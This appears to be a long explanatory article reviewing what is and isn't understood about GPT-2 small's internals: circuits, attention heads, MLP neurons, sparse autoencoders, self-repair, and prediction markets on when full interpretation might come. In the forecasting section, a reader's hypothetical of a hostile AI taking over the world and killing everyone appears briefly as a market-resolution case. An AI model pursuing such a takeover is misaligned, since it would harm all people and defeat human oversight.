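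According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), this is the most replicated task in circuit-finding research. Developers of automated search methods now use the list of heads as an answer key. *CircuitKIT* compares the results of six methods with the published groups, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores its method on finding the eight backup heads. The list is a reasonable check that a method finds known heads, but it failed its hardest completeness test, so a head that isn't on it may still belong to the mechanism.

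The circuit is also famous, and if a language model can already recite much of it, asking the model to explain it is a poor test of whether the model can do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which refers to published work and lists particular heads. The description is mostly good, but it wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery and has the S-inhibition heads suppress John's logit directly, when they act on the name movers' attention.

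### The same task with two heads

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found a much simpler solution in a model trained only on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence contains two names, then one of them again, then a marker, after which the model has to give the other name. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The model gets all of them right with one layer of two heads, a residual stream 8 numbers wide, and no MLP or LayerNorm.

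The first head attends about equally to the first two names and adds both to the output. The second head attends to the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once. Its output mostly adds the right answer and subtracts the wrong one. For Mary and John, the two outputs add up to

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

With only one head, the model gives each name a probability of about 50%. The two heads' roles overlap slightly, since the second head also adds a little of both names.

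Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated than their tasks require, because the models have to learn so many tasks at once. That may partly explain why GPT-2 small's circuit has 26 heads, but the symbolic task is also far easier. GPT-2 small has to find the names among other words, in sentences of different lengths, while the names in the symbolic sequences always occupy the same three positions. Without position embeddings, the accuracy of the small model trained on those sequences drops to about 70%. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so nobody tested that model on a sequence it hadn't seen.

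Models can solve even this small task in more than one way. A model with two layers and one head per layer did about as well by gathering information at the repeated name in the first layer and reading it from there in the second. This solution is somewhat closer to the chain of heads in GPT-2 small, and it shows that a model's architecture affects which solution it learns.

### Finding a later year

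MLPs account for much more of the explained computation in the second circuit. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, the total probability the model assigned to later years was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for earlier or equal years.

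Seven attention heads in the circuit attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in the last four layers, 8 to 11, then do the comparison. MLP 8 acts mainly through the later ones, while MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all years after the start year. MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50 years, perhaps because few wars or pilgrimages last longer.

To test the circuit, the researchers gave the rest of the model a sentence whose start year ended in "01", for which almost any year is a valid answer. The difference in probability was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. In the reverse experiment, they gave the altered sentence only to the circuit, and the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the model assigned more probability to the wrong years than to the right ones.

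They also looked inside MLP 10 and found that no single neuron does the comparison. This has to be so, because a neuron always raises and lowers the same logits and can only do it more or less strongly, while the correct cut-off changes with the start year. But several neurons can do the comparison together. In this invented example, one neuron becomes active when the start year is at least 20 and lowers the logits of years up to 20. Two others do the same at 40 and 60:

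| Start year | Active neurons | Years up to 20 | 21 to 40 | 41 to 60 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The cut-off moves in the right direction, but it is imprecise, because with a start year of 45, the year 42 gets no penalty. More neurons would make it sharper. The real neurons are less tidy, but the ten most important ones in MLP 10 add up to a rough version of greater-than, and including more of them improves it.

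Hanna and colleagues say they can't conclusively explain how the MLPs do this. They found that the model represents the start years in numerical order, but the MLPs may not use this order, because removing the directions that contained it hardly affected the model's performance.

The circuit worked nearly as well on sentences about wars that "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and on price ranges. On a list of increasing years, it recovered only 68% of the model's performance. Adding one more MLP and two attention heads raised this to 90%.

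The same circuit also produces mistakes. When a prompt gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the right answer is an earlier year, but GPT-2 small still predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with BC dates. For "17YY is smaller than 17", with two digits in place of YY, the circuit would give a right answer, but the model uses other parts and repeats the first number. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is between memorised answers and a general understanding of numbers. It could be a lookup table from start years to later years, which the model sometimes uses in the wrong context.

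### Can transcoders recover the same circuit?

Since MLPs do the comparison, the task is a natural test for transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies cross-layer transcoders to it, in which each feature reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders with 589,824 features in total on 100 million tokens of web text. They then identified the features that contributed most to the model's predictions for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

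Some of these features favour later years, but few depend on the start year in the right way. The one that contributes most to the prediction "18" mainly raises the logits of years after 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it can favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature works only for start years from 06 to 14, another works only for 11, and one favours small numbers.

The researchers also found features that Hanna and colleagues hadn't reported. One raises the logits of even numbers when the start year is odd. On ordinary text, it responds to words that come before the second half of a contrast, such as "and" in "pros and cons". Another favours multiples of five.

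The transcoders found individually relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, which Goodfire presents as a success, but together the features look more like a collection of special cases than the published circuit. This may be because the researchers chose all the features using a single start year, and they suggest that combining many sentences might give a cleaner result. The transcoders are also imperfect, with a token accuracy of 59%, so some of the odd features may not belong to GPT-2 small. The analysis measures which years each feature favours, but the researchers don't report removing features to test whether they are necessary.

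### A head that suppresses repeated words

Researchers found both circuits using artificial sentences that share a narrow pattern. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) instead tried to explain what a single head does on ordinary text. They chose head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), one of the two negative name movers.

If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict " love" again. Suppose they give " love" a probability of 50% and " war" 25% (invented numbers). If the head then lowers the logit of " love" by 2, the probability of " love" falls to 12% and that of " war" rises to 44%.

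This explains why the head had seemed to work against the right answer. In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict " Mary", which occurs earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it like any other repeated word. In repeated sequences of random tokens, it also suppresses the correct continuation, more than any other head does. Suppressing repeated words hurts performance on these tasks but helps on average. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

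The weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 96% of tokens, it would attend most to that same token.

To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression accounts for, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and kept only the part of each token's output that lowers that token's logit. They ran this reduced head on OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. The KL divergence between the two was 23.1% of the divergence caused by ablating the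 head's direct effect entirely, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of that effect. The share rises to 88% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most.

Most of the missing part comes from restricting what the head writes. Restricting only that would have given 81%, while restricting only where the head reads would have given 95%.

This is much stronger evidence than a test on one kind of sentence, but it doesn't fully explain the head. The reduced version uses the real head's attention weights, so the test doesn't require an explanation of how strongly the head suppresses a word. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when the head does this or by how much. The 76.9% also covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though most of its effect on the loss is direct.

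In 2023, McDougall et al. believed their account of attention head 10.7 was the most comprehensive of any component in a language model. The head has about 200,000 parameters, or 0.16% of GPT-2 small's total.

### A survey of all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs to look at every head in the model. They trained each SAE on the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer side by side, so every feature's direction consists of 12 segments, one per head. The longer a head's segment, the more that head contributes to the feature. For each head, one of the researchers examined the ten features to which it contributes most and judged whether they had anything in common:

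| The head's ten main features | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Several unrelated kinds | 118 |

About 90% of GPT-2 small's attention heads seem to do more than one job. Heads in the first four layers mostly handle single words, common word pairs and grammar. Heads in the middle layers respond to more abstract things, such as phrases about reasoning, time or distance. Heads in the last layer mostly handle grammar again.

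The researchers checked one of these findings without the SAEs. According to the survey, head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. On test sentences of each kind, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. The head has at least one other role, as one of the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found.

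Other heads also have different roles in different accounts. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 help detect the repeated name in the first circuit and copy the start year in the second. Head 9.1, which also belongs to the second circuit, is a "successor" head that predicts the next item in a series of numbers, dates or letters. A description of a head based on only one circuit would therefore be correct but incomplete. The two circuits together include only 31 of the model's 144 heads.

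The survey can also distinguish between heads that seem redundant, such as the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Their features suggest that head 5.1 mainly continues a repetition when at least two tokens in a row match, while one is enough for head 5.5. When the researchers edited real passages with longer matches so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

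Few of the survey's other labels have been tested this way. Each depends on one person's judgement of ten features, and some heads could be counted differently. For example, head 5.10's features all track the subject of the text, but the subjects are unrelated. The researcher recorded the head as having several jobs, though "context" could have counted as one. The SAEs are also approximate, and in the first layer and the last five they were too inaccurate for Kissane and colleagues to trace the whole name circuit through features.

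HeadVis, a newer tool presented in the online interpretability publication Transformer Circuits Thread, makes it quicker to find heads worth studying. It plots all of a model's heads by measures the user chooses, so unusual ones stand out, but the user still has to work out what those heads do. Kissane and colleagues' survey describes what GPT-2 small's heads write, but not what determines where they attend.

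## Which parts of GPT-2 small remain unexplained?

Most of GPT-2 small is still unexplained. Researchers haven't studied some parts closely, and more work with existing methods would help there. They have described other parts only on one narrow kind of sentence, and wider tests would help because those parts may do something else on ordinary text. The rest will need better methods, because current ones can't split them into pieces that make sense on their own.

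The MLPs are the biggest gap. They contain 56.7 million parameters, or 46% of the model, and researchers know less about their 36,864 neurons than about the 144 attention heads.

### A program in the last MLP?

In *Darkness Visible*, a single-author preprint, Balogh (2026) claims to have read part of the last MLP as a program. The paper gives roles to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and describes the other 3,040 or so as entangled.

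Seven of the 27 are "consensus" neurons, which are active on most tokens and seem to respond to different signs of ordinary text. One of them responds to dollar signs, dates and names. The other 20 are "exception" neurons, which matter when the text is harder to predict. Five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten mostly lower the logits of wrong candidates, and five respond to the boundaries of paragraphs and clauses. Neuron 2123, one of the five that promote common words, indicates whether the exception path is in use.

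There is good evidence that these neurons are related. In an earlier preprint, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh found that neuron 2123 was active on 94.7% of the tokens where no consensus neuron was active, and on 0.5% of those where all seven were. None of 1,000 random sets of eight neurons with roughly similar activity had nearly as large a difference, and an untrained network had no such pattern.

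But the neurons don't control the layer in the way that a program's "if" statement would. The next table shows what happens to the model's perplexity when Balogh sets different neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Neuron 2123 | less than 0.1% |
| The five that favour common words | +0.2% |
| The ten that suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| The five that respond to boundaries | −0.3% |
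| All 20 exception neurons | +2.1% |
| The whole last MLP | +16.9% |

Balogh accepts that neuron 2123 is only an indicator, and compares it to a display that shows the result of a vote. The last row comes from the earlier preprint, which used more text. Removing the whole MLP raises the loss by 0.15 nats, and removing the 20 exception neurons raises it by 0.02 nats, about an eighth as much. Most of what the layer contributes therefore seems to come from neurons outside the exception group.

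Balogh also used 160 prompts to test what the 3,040 entangled neurons contribute to factual predictions. Their combined output ranked the right token in the top ten for only 18 prompts. It ranked " second" first after "300,000 km per", but ranked " Paris" 6,092nd after a prompt ending in "France is". Balogh concludes that the last MLP mostly adjusts predictions that earlier parts of the model have already made. Even if that is right, it describes the neurons as a group and doesn't explain what any individual neuron does.

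### Problems with the account

Nobody else seems to have published a check of these results, but the two preprints contain enough data to raise some doubts.

The evidence conflicts on whether the last MLP does harm when at least five consensus neurons are active. On such tokens, the MLP lowers the average probability of the right answer. Balogh suggests that skipping the MLP when all seven are active would improve predictions, but according to the earlier preprint, removing it on those tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%.

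Both measurements can be correct, because loss is much more sensitive to very low probabilities than the average probability is. Suppose the model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.01 without the MLP, and 0.76 and 0.02 with it. The average probability falls from 0.405 to 0.390, but the average loss also falls, from 2.41 to 2.09 nats. Since GPT-2 was trained to reduce its loss, the MLP's effect here shouldn't be called "harmful".

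The preprints also report different activity rates for neuron 2123. The earlier one counts outputs above 0.1 and gives 11.3% of tokens. The later one also counts outputs below −0.1, which GELU can produce, and gives 70.9%. The broader definition may account for some of the difference, but it can't explain why the rates for outputs above 1.0 also differ, at 6.2% in the earlier preprint and 11.3% in the later one.

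Finally, *Darkness Visible* claims that no other layer has a comparable program. Balogh searched every layer automatically for neurons that are active on the same tokens, scoring each pair from 0 (never together) to 1 (always together). The best pair among the known neurons in the last layer scores 0.998, but the search found nothing above 0.123 in that layer. Its best score in the layer before was 0.384. Because the search missed the known neurons, it can't show that other layers have none like them.

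The pattern didn't appear in GPT-2 medium or large either, but this is weak evidence against it. Balogh looked at layer 11 of both models, which is the last layer only in GPT-2 small. The later preprint predicts that larger models have the same structure in their last layers, but doesn't test this.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives a different account of some neurons in the last layer. These neurons write to the residual stream along directions that have almost no effect on the final read-out, so they hardly change any token's logit directly. But they make the residual stream vector longer, and the final LayerNorm divides by a measure of its length.

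If such a neuron doubles the vector's length, LayerNorm halves every logit. With two candidate tokens, a lead of 2 logits becomes a lead of 1, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 88% to 73%, but the ranking stays the same.

*Darkness Visible* doesn't discuss this work, so it is unclear whether any of the 27 named neurons also adjust confidence. A list of the tokens a neuron favours wouldn't show this, because neurons that adjust confidence do so through LayerNorm and not through any particular token.

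### The other eleven MLPs

Researchers know even less about the earlier MLPs. Hanna and colleagues found that those in layers 8 to 10 help GPT-2 small choose a later year, but that result covers only a few kinds of sentence, and they couldn't fully explain how the neurons make the comparison.

Balogh's earlier preprint briefly surveys all 12 layers. In layers 1 to 3, it found single neurons that seem to mark tokens needing slightly more than a linear calculation. In layers 4 to 6, it found no comparable neurons and no consensus group. The MLPs in those three layers have 14.2 million parameters in total, more than a tenth of the model.

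Balogh also tried to replace the MLPs with simpler formulas. After subtracting the best linear approximation of an MLP's output, Balogh fitted polynomials to the remainder, using the tokens on which the linear approximation was worst. In layer 9, the polynomials never accounted for more than 6% of the variation in new text, and sorting the tokens into groups with separate formulas didn't help. Other kinds of formula might work better, but this result at least rules out an easy summary of what the layer does.

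### Describing neurons automatically

Tens of thousands of neurons are too many to describe by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron after seeing texts that activated it, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The closer the predictions were to the neuron's actual activity, the higher the description scored.

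*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that this score rewards descriptions that are too broad. Its example is a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "responds to the word 'stop'" gets a high score, although it is wrong about every other use of the word. If 50 of 1,000 uses of "stop" were in those phrases, the description would catch all 50 (100% recall) but also wrongly include the other 950 (5% precision).

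Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead described each feature by short patterns of tokens. Their method starts with a text that activates the feature and cuts tokens from the beginning for as long as the feature stays active. It then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced by filler, and treats those as wildcards. For "I told him you can't stop", it might end up with "can't stop". The results varied a lot between features. One feature's patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, while another's had 6% and 5%.

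They then used the patterns to predict the activity of the features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and ran the rest of the model on the predictions. This demanding test improves on scoring descriptions one at a time, because the written descriptions have to replace real activations. The model did better than it would with an explanation covering only pairs of neighbouring tokens, but that is a weak baseline for a model that can use 1,024 tokens of context.

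Descriptions of a model's features may score well even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that features from networks with random weights often score about as well as features from trained networks. A random network still receives real text, so some of its features could respond to particular words even if the network doesn't use those features for anything. The experiments used Pythia, another family of language models, but the warning applies to any project that counts how many parts of GPT-2 have a good description.

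### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If single neurons are the wrong units, one can describe the features of an SAE instead. The features then have to contain everything that later layers need, and for GPT-2 small they don't. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, tested two public SAEs at layer 6 by replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction. They also retuned both SAEs with a more flexible activation function. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own for the middle of the network:

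| SAE | Active features per token | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's | 51 | 0.142 | 15% |
| OpenAI's | 32 | 0.114 | 12% |
| Bloom's, retuned | 52 | 0.101 | 11% |
| OpenAI's, retuned | 32 | 0.096 | 10% |
| Delisle and Tan's | 64 | 0.081 | 8% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the two teams used different test procedures. The SAEs that Yin and colleagues tested score 98.6% to 99.0% on the usual "loss recovered" measure. Yet using Bloom's SAE at this one point in the network does nearly as much damage as deleting the last MLP. A full explanation based on SAEs would need one at every layer, and their errors could build up.

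Another common score, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, is even more misleading. Delisle and Tan found that 97% of this variation in the middle of GPT-2 lies along a single direction. It comes from a few very large values that early MLPs write at certain positions, which attract the attention of later heads. SAEs reproduce this direction almost perfectly. They miss about 14% of the remaining variation, but because the remainder is only 3% of the total, they still score 99.6%.

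The same direction makes the list of important features unreliable. Many combinations of features add up to that direction, and each training run produces a different one. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 in 50 features chosen at random.

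A small penalty on large feature activations can fix this particular problem. It raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6% to 95%. Removing the dominant direction before training also works well. Even then, only 44% to 68% of all features recur from one run to another, depending on the model. A complete list of features from one run would therefore partly reflect the random numbers that run started from.

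### Is the missing part made of features?

Gao and colleagues found signs that only part of the error consists of rare features that a larger SAE could learn. As they made their SAEs for GPT-4 larger, the error fell along a curve that seemed to level off above zero, possibly because the activations contain some unstructured noise, which no SAE can compress.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the SAE's error into the part they could predict by multiplying the original activations by a fixed matrix and the part they couldn't. The predictable part was about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. It probably includes many features that the SAE hasn't learned yet.

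The unpredictable half seems to be different. As the SAEs grew, it stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of active features stayed the same. New SAEs trained on it worked worse than SAEs trained on the predictable half, and their features were harder to interpret. It still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. If GPT-2 small is similar, larger SAEs alone won't give a full account of its activations. That similarity is still a guess, because Engels and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which are much larger and newer.

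*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that SAE errors did not have an unusually large effect on the model's output when compared with random errors that resemble the way real activations vary. Researchers had suspected that SAE errors were unusually harmful because earlier comparisons used less realistic random errors, which changed the output much less than SAE errors of the same size.

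Even a small error wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of those features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation.

### Why a list of features isn't an explanation

Perfect SAEs for every layer would show researchers which features are active at each point, but not how the model gets from one set to the next. If a feature for "located in Paris" becomes active in layer 5 at the word " Tower", an MLP may have computed it from features for "Eiffel" and "Tower", or an attention head may have brought it from an earlier sentence about Paris. The lists of active features could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look at the weights or intervene in the network to find out which happened.

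Even a complete table of how strongly each feature affects every feature in the next layer would be inadequate, because neurons respond to combinations of features. The table would also be very large. With 24,576 features in each layer, it would cover 604 million pairs, compared with 7.09 million parameters in the layer between them, although most pairs may not matter.

Transcoders and parameter decomposition are attempts to describe these steps more directly, though neither gives a full account of them yet.

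### When the model compensates for damage

Ablation works badly when other parts take over for the ablated one, an effect called self-repair. Eight backup heads did this in the name circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes two ways self-repair can happen without any dedicated backup. In one, later neurons normally cancel part of an earlier head's effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of " Paris", and a few MLP neurons respond by subtracting 1.4, for a net effect of 0.6. If a researcher ablates the head, the neurons stop subtracting. The logit then falls by only 0.6, which makes the head seem less than a third as important as its direct effect would suggest.

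The other way the remaining parts can make up for a removed one is through LayerNorm. Suppose two parts write vectors of length 3 and 4 to the residual stream at right angles, giving a combined length of 5. Removing the first leaves a vector of length 4, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the second part's effect on the logits grows by 25%. This makes up for some of the damage without any mechanism that detects it.

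Ablating several parts at once can reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. In the name circuit, researchers could guess which heads to test together because they already knew the task, but they have no such guide for ordinary text.

### Computations that no single head performs

Some computations are spread over several heads even in the undamaged model. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied heads in GPT-2 small's first layer whose combined output is close to a weighted sum of the surrounding tokens. MLP neurons use this sum to detect general properties of the text, and one of them distinguishes American from Commonwealth English.

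Testing heads one at a time can be misleading when several heads jointly activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and British spellings contribute 0.40 through one head, 0.35 through another and 0.30 through a third. Removing any one of these heads turns the neuron off, so each could appear to be the head that detects British spelling. But no single head detects it alone, and each also carries information about many other properties of the text.

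The paper's method approximates the heads as a group and finds such neurons mostly from the weights, with one sample text for calibration. It can find a neuron that was never active on that text, without searching a large collection of examples. However, it works only for certain heads in the first layer. Heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have changed, so a simple sum over the original tokens can't predict their output.

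### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Because LayerNorm makes every other part harder to study, some researchers have tried to remove it. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) gradually removed the LayerNorms from GPT-2 small while training it on another 500 million tokens, a fraction of the original training data. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to all four GPT-2 models. Larger models needed more training data, but the amount grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

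In the new models, the contributions of the last layer's components to the logits add up exactly, without the usual assumption that LayerNorm's divisor is constant. LayerNorm also can't cause self-repair in these models.

But Baroni and colleagues found that the neurons that adjust confidence are inactive in the models without LayerNorm. The extra training therefore simplified the arithmetic but also removed a mechanism that an explanation of the original 2019 model has to include.

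### What is missing, part by part

| Part | Share of parameters | Best account so far | What is unexplained | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | 32% | Lookup tables that give each token and position a starting vector | What the numbers in each row mean to later layers | Little studied |
| Attention heads | 23% | Copy suppression covers 76.9% of head 10.7's direct effect; two circuits include 31 heads; a survey labels what all 144 write | Where most heads attend and why; how about 90% of them combine several jobs | Most tests use narrow inputs |
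| MLPs in layers 0 to 7 | 30% | A few neurons in layer 0 that respond to context; single neurons of interest in some other layers | Nearly everything | Little studied |
| MLPs in layers 8 to 10 | 11% | They help choose a later year | How their neurons compare years, and what they do on other text | Narrow inputs |
| MLP in layer 11 | 4% | 27 neurons with named roles, from one unreplicated project; neurons that adjust confidence | What about 3,040 neurons do | Neurons are hard to separate |
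| LayerNorms | 0.03% | The formula is known, and retrained models work almost as well without them | How much each part's effect depends on them in the original model | Their effect can't be separated from the other parts |
| Residual stream | none | SAE features, which raise the loss by 0.08 to 0.14 nats at one layer | The reconstruction error, and why many features differ between training runs | Current methods can't split it fully |
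| Interactions between parts | none | Backup heads in one circuit; two general causes of self-repair | Which parts compensate for or depend on each other on ordinary text | Too many combinations to test |

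## When do forecasters expect a GPT-2-sized model to be fully interpreted?

Few people have tried to forecast when researchers will fully interpret a GPT-2-sized model. The forecasts with a date are either vague about what counts as full interpretation or concern a different goal. The one forecast with detailed terms has no real deadline.

Two of the forecasts are questions on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. A "yes" share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who thinks the chance is 30% should buy below 0.30 and sell above it. The price is a reasonable summary of what traders believe if enough people trade, but with only a handful of traders it may just reflect the most recent trader's opinion.

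### Leo Gao's market

In *leogao's shortform*, his running thread of short posts on the Alignment Forum, Gao announced a market on the chance of getting "ambitious mechanistic interpretability to GPT-2 level". He refers to a deadline of 2028 in his replies to readers. "GPT-2 level" suggests any model of about GPT-2's ability, which could include a new one trained to be interpretable. Gao doesn't specify what test an explanation would have to pass, or give the market's probability, in either the announcement or the replies.

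The replies do settle how AI assistance would count. One reader expected nearly every route to success to rely heavily on AI, and asked what would happen if a hostile AI took over the world and then solved the problem for itself. Gao gave these rulings:

| What happens | Resolution |
|---|---|
| Researchers succeed in time, and AI assistants do much of the work | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone before 2028, whatever it works out afterwards | Cancelled, or maybe no |
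| People make advanced AI safe without interpretability, and only solve interpretability after AI has transformed the world | Cancelled |

When Manifold cancels a question, traders get their money back, so the price should reflect the probability of success given that the question isn't cancelled. Suppose a trader sees a 15% chance that researchers succeed in time, a 25% chance that the market is cancelled, and a 60% chance that the researchers fail without a cancellation. The fair price is then 15 / (15 + 60) = 20%, rather than 15%. This correction could be large for someone who expects very rapid progress, but it would be tiny for Gao, who considers it extremely unlikely that AI will be capable of taking over by 2028.

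Gao chose the rulings to fit the market's purpose, which is to show whether people think this is a good direction for research. If interpretability arrives only after the danger has passed or the disaster has happened, the research will have come too late to help.

Another reader objected to judging the research this way. They doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028, but thought the work would be valuable anyway. SAEs, for instance, rest on assumptions about how networks arrange their activations, and researchers can test those assumptions on small networks that they understand rigorously. Gao answered that a prediction market needs a clear cutoff, and suggested that the reader make a different market. The reader's objection is still reasonable, because a low price would be evidence about the deadline but little evidence about whether the research is worth doing.

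### A question that can never resolve "no"

The other market, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, covers only the standard GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. It excludes all modified versions, so a model trained to be sparse wouldn't count, and neither would GPT-2 with its LayerNorms removed. The terms don't specify which of the four sizes counts.

The question resolves only if the research community widely agrees that it fully understands the model's internal operations across a broad range of tasks. The terms list three signs of agreement: papers at leading conferences that declare the problem solved, acceptance in places such as the Alignment Forum, and benchmark studies in which researchers reliably explain, predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. A single paper isn't enough. Elsewhere, the terms require only a sufficient understanding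 of "the majority" of the computations, which is a much weaker requirement than understanding all of them.

A copy of the Manifold page from April 2025 shows a probability of 36% and six traders. A year later, the probability was 33%, with eight traders. One small bet could have caused the drop, so it is weak evidence of growing pessimism.

The larger problem is that the question resolves "yes" once there is a consensus and otherwise stays open, whatever the year. "No" is never a possible outcome. One commenter pointed this out and advised the question's creator to change the title, which asks for a percentage, and preferably to cancel the question. A price of 33% is compatible with very different beliefs:

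- GPT-2 is about one-third understood. This is what the title asks, although the terms rule out partial resolutions.
- There is a one-in-three chance that anyone will ever understand it fully.
- Success is certain, but it will take about 12 years, and traders want a return of 10% a year for tying up their money.
- Success is certain, but it will take about 23 years, and traders want 5% a year.

The last two follow from compound interest. At 5% a year, 33 units grow to 100 in about 23 years. Manifold shows 2055 as the closing year, but the price isn't a forecast for 2055, because the date doesn't matter under the market's terms.

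### How related questions turned out

In December 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Despite its title, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) counted problems that the public lists recorded as having existing work, whether or not the work solved them. It resolved at 14%.

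Twelve problems met that condition when the market opened in July 2023, and 29 did by the start of 2025. The real number could be lower if some of the 29 had only partial answers, or higher if people solved problems without updating the lists. At the same pace, about one new problem a month, the other 171 would take over 14 years. That figure doesn't estimate when a model will be fully interpreted, because the problems were separate research questions and solving all of them wouldn't explain a whole model. The count roughly tracks how quickly people took up a published list of problems, and it doesn't show whether forecasters are too optimistic or pessimistic.

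A market can also resolve "no" because an event comes late. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable* was a market on whether OpenAI would share such a model with an organisation focused on AI alignment by the end of 2024, and it resolved "no". By 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim were studying the individual weights of one of OpenAI's sparse models, so something close to the event did happen.

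The most active related question is about whether anyone will have found, by the end of 2026, a kind of pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to earlier AI researchers. This is a different goal from full interpretation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, will judge the outcome. In May 2026, the probability on Manifold was 26%, with 789 traders.

Yudkowsky gives an experiment on GPT-J, an openly available language model, as an example of a result that doesn't qualify. Researchers changed the model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Programmers of early AI systems wrote down facts of that kind by hand. The edited model could also give directions from Berlin to the tower in Rome, but the researchers hadn't explained how it did so, and Yudkowsky wants to see that kind of mechanism explained.

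Answering one of these questions would not answer the other, since someone could find one unfamiliar mechanism and leave the rest of the model unexplained, or explain all of GPT-2 and find only familiar mechanisms. Still, the low price suggests that many informed people doubt whether interpretability has uncovered much new about how language models work.

### Forecasts by researchers and executives

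Gao has also described a route to an interpretable GPT-2, without giving dates. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he writes that researchers could get to an interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, by designing good metrics and steadily improving their scores, and that studying this model would teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He adds that full understanding might not be possible, and calls the work a big bet with a big payoff. He was bolder in a late 2025 interview with MIT Technology Review, saying that a fully interpretable GPT-3 might be possible within a few years. In each case he means a new model of similar ability, not the one OpenAI released.

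Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, has the most ambitious dated target. Introducing him in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, the host says Ho predicts that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". That would presumably include a GPT-2-sized model. But the wording is the host's, and there is no agreed test for "decode". Ho also runs a company that sells interpretability, which gives him a reason to sound confident. In May 2026, Goodfire's own researchers were much more cautious about how far they understood a model half the size of GPT-2 small.

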